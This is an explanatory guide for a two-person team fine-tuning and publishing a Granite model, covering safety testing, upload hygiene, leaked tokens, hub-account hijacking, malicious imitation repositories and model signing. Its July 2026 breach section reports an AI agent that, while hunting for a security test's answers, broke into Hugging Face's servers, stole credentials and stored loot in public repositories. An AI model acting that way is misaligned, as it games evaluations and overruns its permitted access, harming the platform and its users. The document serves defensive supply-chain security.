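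New content seems to reduce safety more than the training process does. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a model on its own answers to the Dolly questions, and its safety fell far less than with the original answers. That doesn't help the pair much, since they want to teach the model their own replies. All their examples help a customer, so their data may affect the model more like Alpaca than like exam questions. They should run the same few hundred harmful requests on Granite and the tuned model. Because seeds matter so much, they need to repeat the test after every training run, even if only the seed has changed.

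### Testing the finished package

The last test compares the packaged model with the training checkpoint, which for the pair is the original Granite plus the separate adapter. The pair should copy only the files they intend to publish into a new container, install the software versions that the model card recommends, and disconnect the network before running the test. The package then can't use a tokenizer or settings file left on the workstation or fetch one from the hub.

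Requiring identical answers would be too strict, because rounding also varies when a finished model runs. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a different GPU or batch size can change the text even when the software always picks the most likely token. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply may differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore examines token probabilities rather than only comparing the final text.

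The pair can do this with a hundred emails that they kept out of training:

1. Generate a reply to each email with the training checkpoint, and save the tokens and their probabilities.
2. Give the packaged model the same emails and replies, and record the probability it assigns to each token of the reply. Both models then process identical text, so one early difference can't change everything after it.
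3. Repeat the measurement on the training checkpoint with a different batch size. This shows how much the probabilities vary without any fault.
4. Do the same with the original Granite model, without the adapter.
5. Let the packaged model write its own replies, and check that they stop and use the right format.

The packaged model's probabilities should be close to the checkpoint's and clearly different from the original Granite's. If they are closer to Granite's, the merge has probably erased much of the training. Wen and colleagues treat a difference between gradients as a fault if it exceeds four times the normal variation. That threshold is a reasonable starting point for a 16-bit package, but a 4-bit version will differ more. For each GGUF file, the pair also need to read the replies, count mistakes and repeat the harmful requests. If a file fails, they can test the merged 16-bit model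 to see whether the fault arose before or during quantization.

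## What can go wrong during the upload and after it?

An upload can stop halfway or include files that nobody meant to publish. Later, the files behind a model's name can change if the owner updates them or somebody else gains control of the repository. The hub's software catches most transfer errors, but publishers and users have to handle the remaining problems.

### From the folder to the commit

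The pair have copied the tested package to the second computer, which holds their publishing token. When they start the upload, the program sends this token to the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, the hub issues a second token for Xet, its storage system for large files, only if the first token has write access to the target repository and branch.

Next, the program selects everything in the folder by default, except Git's internal folders and anything excluded by a .gitignore file. It reads each file once, and as it reads, it cuts the file into chunks, computes the file's hash and sends any chunks that the storage system doesn't already have. The storage system checks that the blocks of chunks are intact and records the SHA-256 hash of the whole file. Finally, the program creates a commit, and the new files appear on the branch.

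If the upload is a single commit, people who download the model get either the old files or the new ones. If Hugging Face's program splits the upload into several commits, someone who downloads between two of them gets a mixture of old and new files. An interrupted upload can leave that mixture in place until the owner reruns the command, which skips the files already on the hub. The pair's folder has about fifteen files and should fit in one commit, but uploading them one by one would create a separate commit for each.

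Uploading a folder adds and replaces files but doesn't remove old ones by default. If the pair publish a corrected merge but forget to make a new GGUF file, the old one stays in the repository beside the new weights, and people who run models locally keep downloading the faulty version. The `delete_patterns` setting removes chosen files in the same commit as the upload.

### Errors that the hashes catch

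If a bad connection truncates or alters a block, the integrity check fails and the program can send the block again. Anyone who downloads the file can also use the recorded SHA-256 hash to confirm that the hub reassembled the blocks correctly.

However, these checks only compare the hub's copy with the file that the program read. They will pass even if a merge stopped halfway and left last week's weights in two of the four files, or if a hostile package changed the weights before the upload. Reading each file only once saves time, but if a failing disk returns a wrong byte, the hash and the transfer will both use that byte and still match.

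To detect such changes, the pair should compute their own SHA-256 hash of every file on the workstation immediately after the final test, and again on the second computer before uploading. Comparing the hashes also checks the copy between the two machines, but it can't reveal a mistake that was already in the files during the test.

Hugging Face's library can also upload in the background while training continues, or at regular intervals. The interval uploader silently ignores errors and retries at the next interval, which is reasonable for logs. Automatic uploads are a poor choice for a finished model because they can publish files that nobody has tested or that the training program is still writing. They also require a publishing token on the training machine.

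### Files that don't belong in the upload

If the pair upload their working folder instead of a clean one, they may publish much more than the model.

| Files | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| .env files, scripts and notebooks | Access tokens, passwords and the output of earlier runs |
| Training data and temporary copies | The customers' emails |
| Logs, including those from experiment trackers | User names, folder names and any emails that the script printed |
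| optimizer.pt | Traces of the training data, in principle |
| training_args.bin | The run's settings, including local folder names |

Researchers have reconstructed training text from individual gradients. The optimizer file holds only averages over many examples, which should reveal much less, but users don't need the file, so the pair have no reason to take the small risk of uploading it.

A .gitignore file gives limited protection. Hugging Face's uploader reads only the one at the top of the folder and ignores any in subfolders. Python 3.13, for example, puts a .gitignore file inside each new virtual environment so that Git skips the environment, but the uploader would still send the environment's files. A list of files to ignore also fails whenever a script creates a file that nobody expected.

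It's safer to list the files that should be uploaded. The upload function's `allow_patterns` setting takes this list and leaves out every file that doesn't match. The list should name each JSON file separately, because the pattern `*.json` would also match a file called `customer_emails.json`.

Even a clean folder can expose customers if the model has memorised their emails. Before publishing, the pair can give the model the first half of some training emails and check whether it completes them word for word. They should also remove names, addresses and order numbers from the emails before training, because no such test can try every prompt.

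### What the hub's scans can miss

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware at each commit, but Cornelißen reports that the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. The hub also runs TruffleHog, a program that searches for passwords, tokens and keys, on every new or changed file.

TruffleHog tests each secret it finds with the service the secret belongs to. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the owner gets an email only if the test confirms that the secret works. A network error can prevent the test, so a secret may still be valid even if the owner gets no email. The password for a database inside the pair's office would be particularly hard to test from outside. TruffleHog looks for secrets such as passwords, so it won't warn the pair about customers' emails in the folder.

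Hugging Face scans for secrets with TruffleHog's `filesystem` command after the upload, so a secret in a public repository is already exposed when the warning arrives. The pair can run the same command on their own folder before uploading.

They can also upload to a private repository first and make it public after checking it. If they find a secret, they should start again with a new repository, because making the old one public would also publish its history, which still contains the secret even if they delete the file.

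### Why deleting a file may not remove it

Hugging Face's *Buckets* describes hub repositories as based on Git, which keeps a history of every file. Deleting a file creates a new commit without it, but anyone with access to the repository can still retrieve the file from the earlier commit.

To remove the file from the history, the owner has to rewrite the history or delete the whole repository. Rewriting changes the hashes of later commits, so it can break the revisions that users have pinned. Neither method removes copies that other people have already made. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories whose files Hugging Face had sent to VirusTotal for malware scanning. Researchers with a VirusTotal subscription could still get the files there.

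If the pair publish a token, they should revoke it by deleting it in the account settings before they try to remove the file. Anyone who finds somebody else's token can report it to an address that Hugging Face provides. Hugging Face then disables the token immediately and emails its owner.

The pair can't revoke customers' emails. They would need to make the repository private at once, then delete it and find out whether data-protection law requires them to notify anyone. They can store any checkpoints and logs they want to keep in Hugging Face buckets, which have no version history.

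### How often hub tokens leak

GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* gives a rate of 114 token occurrences per million commits, or about one for every 8,800 commits. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, gives no date for this figure. A token that appears in several places can count several times. Some of the tokens may no longer work.

In late 2023 the company Lasso Security tested tokens it had found in public code on Hugging Face and GitHub. It found that 1,681 were valid and that 655 of those had write permission. Some gave access to the repositories of large companies. The count predates Hugging Face's fine-grained tokens, so it is a poor guide to how much damage a leaked token could do now.

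The damage depends on the type of token:

| Token | What a thief could change | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Plain write token | Every repository its owner can write to, including an organisation's | Until someone revokes it |
| Fine-grained token for one repository | That repository | Until someone revokes it |
| Trusted Publishers token for one repository | That repository | For a short time after an automated job starts |

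Trusted Publishers is Hugging Face's system for automated releases. A service such as GitHub Actions proves its identity to the hub at the start of each job and receives a short-lived token, so the team doesn't have to store one. But someone who takes over the team's GitHub account may be able to start a release, much as the attacker did at LiteLLM in October.

Because the pair publish by hand and only occasionally, they can create a fine-grained token for their one repository before each release and delete it afterwards. This gives them most of the benefit without an automated system. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduces ready-made sets of permissions, including "Write" and "Full Access". The pair should choose the custom option instead and check that the token covers only the repository they're updating.

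### Changes behind the same name

Users normally refer to a model by its account and name, such as ibm-granite/granite-4.1-8b, and get whatever is on the main branch that day. An update made for a good reason can still change the answers in a product that worked the day before. An attacker can also use an update, as when one of the accounts that Düzgün investigated replaced its chat templates after publication.

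Someone who steals an account can upload altered files to a model that people already trust. The repository keeps its download count and likes, and the organisation keeps its verified badge. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, but a stolen write token works without the second factor.

Owners can also approve a harmful change themselves. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository through a pull request, which the owner then accepts or rejects. In February 2024 HiddenLayer reported a flaw in a Hugging Face service that converted pickle weights to safetensors and proposed the results through an official bot account. The service had to open each pickle to convert it, so an attacker could have used a malicious pickle to run code inside the service, steal the bot's token, and propose altered weights to any public repository under the bot's name.

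That study is more than two years old, but any automated request to replace weights raises the same problem, because nobody can review gigabytes of numbers by reading them. An owner who wants the new format can convert the original weights in an isolated container and compare the resulting tensors with the proposed ones. The pair already publish safetensors, so they can reject such requests.

In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that people could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and create models with the same names as the old ones. Any program that still used an old address would then download the new files. This could also happen with models that had moved to another account. The hub redirected the old address to the new one, but the redirect stopped working if someone registered the old account name and created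 a model with the same name.

Unit 42 tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face in their catalogues. The researchers registered abandoned names and got their own code to run on the servers where these services hosted the models. Google then began scanning for abandoned names every day. This is worrying because a customer could have chosen the model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue without ever visiting Hugging Face.

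Specifying a full commit hash protects users from all these changes. The hash depends on the contents of the commit, so if a new owner uploaded different files, their hash would be different and the download would fail with an error. But users who pin a revision don't receive corrections automatically. A pinned revision can also disappear if its owner deletes the repository, so the pair should keep their own copy of Granite. If their business changes its name, they should keep the old hub account.

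### Imitation models

An attacker who can't take over a trusted name can choose a similar one. Hive Security reports that Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the repository that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, had a model card copied word for word from OpenAI's real privacy-filter model. It also had 667 likes, so a user would have had no reason to suspect it from its description or apparent popularity.

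Another group of imitations appeared that September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The attackers targeted owners of graphics-card servers who run models with the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

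The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user allowed remote code, its script installed a program to mine cryptocurrency, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container and take over the server, so isolation in a container does not make it safe to allow remote code from a stranger.

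MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny had reached 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for all the repositories. As in the GGUF case, these figures don't show how many machines the attack infected. Pluto Security did see nine infected machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

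Hugging Face's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog did not detect what the Python code would do. Pluto Security found the first repositories through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, a copy of the main repository was still available from another account.

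Somebody could imitate the pair's model in the same way, copying their model card and replacing any hashes in it with those of the harmful files. The pair should also put the exact repository name and the hashes on their company's website. A user can then compare the repository's details with those on the website, provided the attacker doesn't also control the website.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

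In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own systems while looking for the answers to a security test. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length.

The agent got in through the servers that process datasets. One route used HDF5, a file format in which a dataset can refer to data in a separate file. The loader followed such references to files on the server and returned their contents to the agent, including secrets and tokens. The other route used a template in a dataset's configuration that let the agent run code on the server. The template was written in Jinja2, the same language as most chat templates. The later timeline is clearer than the company's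 first account, which described the HDF5 route as a loader for remote code.

From there, the agent collected credentials for cloud services and groups of internal servers, and used them to reach more systems. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agent took from 9 to 13 July. The company has since closed both routes, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

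The agent used public Hugging Face repositories to store its tools and some of the data it took. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 files in two of these repositories, which covered less than nine hours of the attack. The files included a login for Amazon's cloud that the agent had uploaded two or three hours after Amazon issued it. Anyone who found the login could have used it for the next three or four hours, until it expired. The same repositories held a database credential that would keep working until somebody replaced it.

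In its first account, Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the hub). It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. The timeline lists five datasets as the only customer content that the agent accessed, and their names suggest a connection with the security test.

HiddenLayer's files include evidence of a change to a container image, but the researchers couldn't tell what the change was for. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hugging Face, because the image may not be one that the company publishes. The files come from only one part of the attack, so they can't show whether the agent changed anything else.

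Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. According to the timeline, the only customer records the agent read were technical data about dataset searches, so replacing tokens was a precaution, but it takes only a few minutes and is worth doing. To find out whether anybody has already changed their model, the pair still need to compare its files with hashes they recorded earlier.

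### Checking the published copy

The pair should check the first upload before announcing it, and repeat the check for every new version:

1. Copy the full commit hash from the repository's history.
2. Download that revision to another computer, into an empty folder and without using a token. This avoids testing a copy that the software has already saved, and confirms that strangers can download the files.
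3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file and compare it with the list from the final test.
4. Look for missing and unexpected files.
5. Disconnect the computer from the network, load the model and run a few of the test emails.

The hub may add a .gitattributes file, and the model card will differ if the pair edited it on the website. They should be able to explain any other difference before they publish the address. They need to sign the model before this check because the signature files belong in the same upload.

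Users then need the full commit hash and an example that passes it to the loading function's `revision` setting. The pair can add the hash to the model card only in a later commit, because editing the card creates a new commit with a different hash. The current card then directs users to the earlier revision that the pair tested. A version label such as "v1.0" is easier to read, but someone with write access can move it to other files, as the attackers did with Trivy's labels.

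If the pair publish only the adapter, they should enter the commit hash of their Granite version in the adapter's settings, so that users don't get a newer version of Granite.

A short script can check each day whether the main branch still points to the commit that the pair expect. If it finds a commit that neither of them made, they should revoke their tokens, warn users and compare the files with their own copy.

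## What do checksums, signatures and provenance records prove?

A checksum proves that a file has not changed since the checksum was computed. A signature also proves who approved the file, and a provenance record adds the signer's account of how they made the model. None of these proves that the model is safe. If an intruder alters the model before the signer signs it, every later check will pass.

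### From one hash to a manifest

Suppose the pair's package contained only four files. The hashes below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 91c7e04b |
| config.json | 5e20aa16 |
| tokenizer.json | c83d71f9 |
| chat_template.jinja | 07b4926d |

A user who downloads the chat template can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the user has the same file as whoever computed the published hash. The user can't tell from the hash who that was, so they have to trust the page where it appeared. A hash stored beside the file can detect a damaged download, but an attacker who can edit the repository can replace both.

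Separate hashes also don't show which files belong together. Someone could combine the new weights with last month's chat template, and both would match hashes the pair had published. A manifest prevents this by listing the whole set, much as a lock file does for software packages. The program can also hash the manifest, which gives one short value for the entire package.

### What a signature adds

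The signing program computes a signature from the manifest using a private key, which the owner keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an attacker edits the manifest, the old signature no longer matches it, and the attacker can't make a valid new one without the private key. The user still has to trust that the public key is the owner's and that nobody else has the private key.

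*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest for the whole model instead of each file. The manifest contains a separate hash for each file, so users have only one signature to check and can still verify only the files they need.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for doing this, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it on 25 June. The signature is in a separate file, usually model.sig, so the model's files don't change and can be in any format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers inside the signature file: the manifest, an envelope around it that holds the signature, and an outer bundle that holds whatever a user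 needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

### Signing with a long-lived key

The two of them could create one key pair and use it for every release. OMS accepts a bare key or a certificate, a signed document that links a public key to a name. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing tool also works with hardware devices that store the private key.

The signature file includes the public key or certificate, but users need to get a trusted copy from somewhere else. Otherwise an attacker could sign the model with a new key and put that key in the file, and the signature would appear valid.

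An attacker who copies the private key can sign anything in its owners' name until users learn to reject that key. The owners would have to distribute a new key and, as Sigstore points out, convince users that it isn't the attacker's.

### Signing through Sigstore

Sigstore is an open-source project with a free public signing service. It replaces the long-lived key with an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Security model* describes these steps:

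1. The signing program creates a pair of keys in the computer's memory.
2. The user logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which confirms who they are.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for a short time.
4. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that only allows additions.
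5. The program discards the private key without ever saving it to disk.

The log entry has a timestamp, so a user can confirm years later that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

The pair no longer have a key to lose, but users now have to trust the identity provider to protect the account and Fulcio to check the login properly. Users also have to trust the five people, from different companies and universities, who hold the root keys for the whole service. A thief who takes over the pair's signing account can get a valid certificate and sign in their name.

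The log lets a company find out afterwards that a rogue insider has released a model in its name, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents it as a way to stop such releases. Somebody has to check the log, because Fulcio doesn't watch for suspicious certificates on its users' behalf. The entries are also public and permanent, so the pair should sign with a business email address instead of a personal one.

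### Checking the signature

A valid signature by itself proves very little, because anyone can open an account with a large identity provider and sign a model. The user therefore has to specify whose signature they expect. Sigstore recommends checking which Sigstore service issued the certificate, which identity provider confirmed the login, and which account was used. The service matters because anyone can set up their own copy of Sigstore, with its own rules for issuing certificates.

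The complete check has these steps:

1. Find out who should have signed the model, from somewhere an attacker with access to the repository can't edit.
2. Check that the certificate comes from the expected service and contains that identity and identity provider.
3. Check the signature on the manifest and the time of the log entry.
4. Recompute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest.
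5. Look for files that the manifest doesn't list.
6. Check that this is the model and version you wanted.

The pair can do this for Granite before they start tuning. The command in IBM's *Signature verification* expects the signer to be Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own identity service to have confirmed the login. It covers steps 2 to 5 and ignores only Git's own files. IBM pins the signing tool to version 1.1.1, which is sensible because the tool is also a package from PyPI. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* goes further and recommends checking the package's hash during installation.

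An attacker could add a pickle or a Python script beside the signed files. The signing tool normally rejects extra files, but it has an option to ignore them, listed in Sigstore's *Releases*. The option is useful if the user keeps notes in the folder, but a fresh download shouldn't need it.

Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a signature check accepts anything the expected signer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore substitute an earlier version with a known fault, or a different model by the same publisher. A user who checks against the full commit hash or the manifest's hash is safe from this.

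A program that verifies signatures has to treat a missing signature as a failure. Anyone who can replace the model can also delete model.sig, so printing a warning and continuing gives no protection against that attacker.

Hashing a model adds little time if it is done during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a 14 GB model after downloading it added 13 seconds to a download of about three minutes. For a 140 GB model, hashing after the download added 53% to the download time, but hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1%.

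### One changed byte

Suppose the pair publish their four files with a signed manifest that lists each file's hash. An attacker then changes one byte of the chat template, and its hash goes from 07b4926d to e61f38a2. The other three files still match the manifest, and the signature is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed. But the template no longer matches its entry, so the check as a whole fails.

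The attacker could try to hide the change in other ways.

| What happened | Files match the manifest | Signature is valid | Certificate identifies the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes one byte of the template | No | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker also updates the manifest | Yes | No | Yes |
| The attacker signs the new manifest from another account | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder changes the template before the pair sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

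If an attacker alters the template and signs it from another account, only a check of the signer's identity will detect the attack. A user who just checks that the signature is valid would accept the altered template.

No check detects tampering that happens before the files are signed. If an intruder alters the template before then, the pair's program hashes the altered version, records the hash, e61f38a2, in the manifest and signs the manifest. The signature correctly proves that the pair approved these exact bytes, even though the intruder had changed them.

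CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and again at publication. If the two manifests differ, the files changed between signings. Comparing them would expose tampering by an intruder who got in after the first signing, but not by one who was already on the machine during training.

The one-byte change would also have passed if the pair had signed only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people often sign only some of the files and treat templates and settings as code they can still edit. The attack in that paper works through the unsigned files, so signing the complete package stops it.

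Red Hat tried a similar test with an earlier Granite model, signing it and then deleting config.json. The tool reported "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because nothing was wrong with the signature and a file was missing.

### A signed model and its quantized copy

IBM's signature covers the 16-bit weights, but many people run a 4-bit GGUF copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign that file too. Their signature proves that they published it, but not that it came from IBM's weights without other changes.

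To check that, somebody has to quantize IBM's weights again and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested how often this is possible, using the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild the file, including the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

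None of the 198 files could have passed, because GGUF has no field for those details. Still, in 148 cases the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, at least from the model that the repository listed as its base.

Quantizing is also much easier to repeat than training. The same program on the same machine produced identical files every time. Different machines sometimes produced different files because some processors multiply and add in one operation, rounding once, while others round after each step. This tiny rounding difference can change the scaling factor for a block of weights. When a compiler setting turned off the combined operation, both tested machines produced identical files. The setting's effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

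Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild a 4-bit copy of Granite-4.2-3B. Using only the model card, they matched 263 of its 363 tensors. The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision without mentioning it on the card. When Liu and Tsai copied those choices from the file, all 363 matched.

The importance matrix, a file of measurements the quantizer uses to identify the weights that matter most, was harder to reproduce. When it was recomputed from the same text and model, none of its 186 entries matched the original. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model, so a publisher has to share the original file for others to reproduce the model exactly.

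The pair could make their own GGUF files checkable by publishing a short record with each one:

- the hashes of the 16-bit input and the importance matrix, if they used one
- the llama.cpp version, compiler, processor type and arithmetic setting
- the precision of each tensor

A successful rebuild shows that no one tampered with the quantization, but it doesn't protect against the attack by Egashira and colleagues, which relies on ordinary quantization to take effect.

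### Records of how a model was made

The list above is a small provenance record. A fuller one would also cover the tuning. The pair could record the commit hash of Granite, the hashes of their training data and lock file, the training settings and the hashes of the finished files. They would sign this record the same way as a manifest.

CoSAI describes the general form of such a claim as "model X has been generated by following process P with inputs I", followed by the identity of whoever attests it. That identity matters most because the signature proves that the attester made the claim, and users have to decide whether to believe them.

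Other people can compare the Granite hashes with IBM's, follow the chain back to IBM's signature, rebuild the GGUF file and rerun any public benchmark. But they can't see the emails, and they can't repeat the training and expect the same weights. A hash of the emails would let the pair show an auditor the same file later, but it wouldn't prove that they trained on that file, or only on that file. Users have to take the producer's word for how the model was trained, what data it was trained on, and whether the workstation was free of malware.

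Special hardware can reduce this dependence by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users then have to trust the hardware and its maker instead.

### SLSA levels and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far users can rely on a build record. At build level 1, the producer provides a record of how they made the file. At level 2, a hosted build service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the code it is building.

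The higher levels make the record harder to forge because the person who wants the result no longer writes it. The pair can reach only level 1 with a model they tune on their own workstation, since level 2 requires a hosted service. To reach a higher level, they would have to move the training to a cloud service and send it their customers' emails, which isn't worthwhile for a small team.

Even a high level doesn't guarantee that what goes into the build is safe. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the hostile version, so an accurate record of that build would have shown that it came from the usual system.

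A bill of materials lists what a product contains, which for an AI model includes the base model, datasets and software packages. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that a bill of materials covers what is in a file, while signed provenance also covers how the file was made. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, can describe AI models.

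An inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset, the pair can look up which of their releases used that dataset. Without an inventory, they would have to search their old scripts, if they had kept them. Chaudhuri and colleagues recall the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a logging package. Many companies didn't know they had the package because it was sometimes twelve layers deep in other software. An AI bill of materials leaves a similar gap, because the pair can't list training data that IBM hasn't disclosed.

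How these documents should fit together isn't settled. ralphbean opened an issue on the signing project's page asking whether the model's signature should also cover the other records. If it did, nobody could swap a record unnoticed, but the pair would have to sign the model again whenever they added a test result.

### Proving that the tuning changed only a little

Provenance records describe how someone tuned a model, but they don't limit what that person did to the weights. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a mathematical proof that a tuned model stays within agreed limits. Let W₀ be one of the base model's matrices, W* the tuned version and Δ = W* − W₀ the change. The parties agree on one or more of these limits:

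| Limit | What it restricts | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ≤ ε | The overall size of Δ | 20–40 KB per layer | 14 ms |
| Rank ≤ r | How complicated Δ is, as in an adapter of rank r | 4–10 KB per matrix, for r = 8 | 5 ms |
| Sparsity ≤ k | The number of weights that changed | 3–5 KB per block, for k = 100 | 9 ms |

The person who tuned the model first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The proof then relies on random tests. For the rank limit, the program turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables, with the weights as coefficients. If Δ has rank r, its polynomial is a sum of r simple products:

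P(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fᵣ(x)gᵣ(y)

The checker picks a random point and tests whether the two sides agree there. If the claim is false, they almost never do.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the complete proof was 3.8 MB. Creating it took 8.2 minutes on one A100 graphics card, and checking it took 0.31 seconds. A general-purpose proof of the same facts would exceed 1 GB.

The norm test looks weaker than Shang and Chen claim. It adds up the entries of Δ with random plus and minus signs, and rejects the model if any of these sums is too large. With 1,000 sums and a 1% error allowance, their formula sets the threshold at 4.9ε. But each sum is typically only about as large as the change itself. Their inequality implies that the test would catch a change 10% over the limit at most 8% of the time. They report that it almost always catches such changes, which doesn't follow from the formula.

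The rank test is exact, so rounding can make an honest merge fail. When the pair merge a rank-16 adapter in BF16, the computer rounds each weight separately, and these small errors would almost certainly raise the rank of Δ far above 16.

The pair don't need such a proof because they publish their weights, so anyone can subtract Granite's weights from theirs and measure the difference. The method is better suited to a company that tunes a customer's model and keeps the result secret.

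A small change can still be harmful. A ROME edit has rank 1, so it would pass any useful rank limit. A poisoned adapter has the same rank as a harmless one of the same design. Shang and Chen argue that backdoors usually need larger or more complicated changes than ordinary tuning, but these cases show that an attacker can often avoid making such changes. Shang and Chen acknowledge that a slight change in the weights can greatly affect behaviour, and they recommend testing the model as well. The proof also doesn't cover the chat template or tokenizer.

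### Who signs models now

Signing was rare on model hubs before 2025. Hugging Face let users sign commits with GPG, an older system based on long-lived keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in April 2024 that few people did, probably because managing the keys was a nuisance and signing slowed uploads. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the hub's own display to check a signature.

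Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using OMS and a long-lived certificate. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same service as the models. An attacker who took over that service could replace both, so it would be safer to save the certificate once and reuse it.

The first full version of the OMS signing tool came out in April 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment that July in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signed models automatically during upload. Each signature identified the uploader by their Kaggle account, so the author had nothing extra to do. Such a signature proves only that someone logged in to the account uploaded those files. Users also still have to trust the hub, because Kaggle is the identity provider.

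IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Red Hat's version of the signing tool was still a technology preview at version 1.0.1, released on 27 April 2026 (PyPI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced Trusted Publishers on 8 June, which protects uploads but doesn't give the downloader a signature to check.

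Sigstore acknowledges in *The Importance of Verification* that signing achieves nothing if nobody checks the signatures, but checking has progressed more slowly than signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that people who run models on servers still had to verify signatures by hand or add a separate tool. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe, a widely used program for serving models, was still under review.

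### Should every model have a signature?

The developers of the OMS tool want signing to become the default. *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training pipeline sign its models through Sigstore. Users who check the producer's signature no longer have to trust the hub, the network or anyone else who handled the files. CoSAI also expects signatures to speed up investigations, because a company can trace a faulty model back to whoever released it.

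The usual counterexample is SolarWinds, a software company whose validly signed updates delivered a backdoor to thousands of organisations in 2020. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) argues that people trusted the malware partly because it was signed, and that companies should scan models as well as verify signatures. Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner, but it also helped to develop OMS, so Pearcy is hardly attacking signing. CoSAI cites the same case as an example of a leaked signing key. That seems wrong, since the attackers got their code into SolarWinds' build system and the company then signed it, which short-lived certificates would not have prevented.

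People in this debate disagree more about what a user should conclude from a signature than about signing itself, which few oppose. The sceptics have the better argument. The OpenSSF case study proposes that hubs display a "signed" status to confirm that a model is authentic. Mir2k, the account that hid Windows malware in GGUF files in November 2026, could have signed those files from its own account, and a hub would have been correct to display them as "signed". Signing by default is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort, but a hub should display the signer's name instead of a general mark of approval.

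## What do small teams check, and what should they check first?

People who reuse models mostly check who published them and how the publisher describes them, and few inspect the files. The available surveys and counts cover developers in general and don't report small teams separately. A small team should first make sure that the training code can't access anything worth stealing. That limits the damage from any malicious package or model file, including ones nobody has identified yet.

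### What people report checking

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in GitHub projects. The survey ran from 15 April to 15 May 2026 and included a question on how people verify a base model.

| Way of verifying a base model | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
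| Tags, model card and other information on the hub | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

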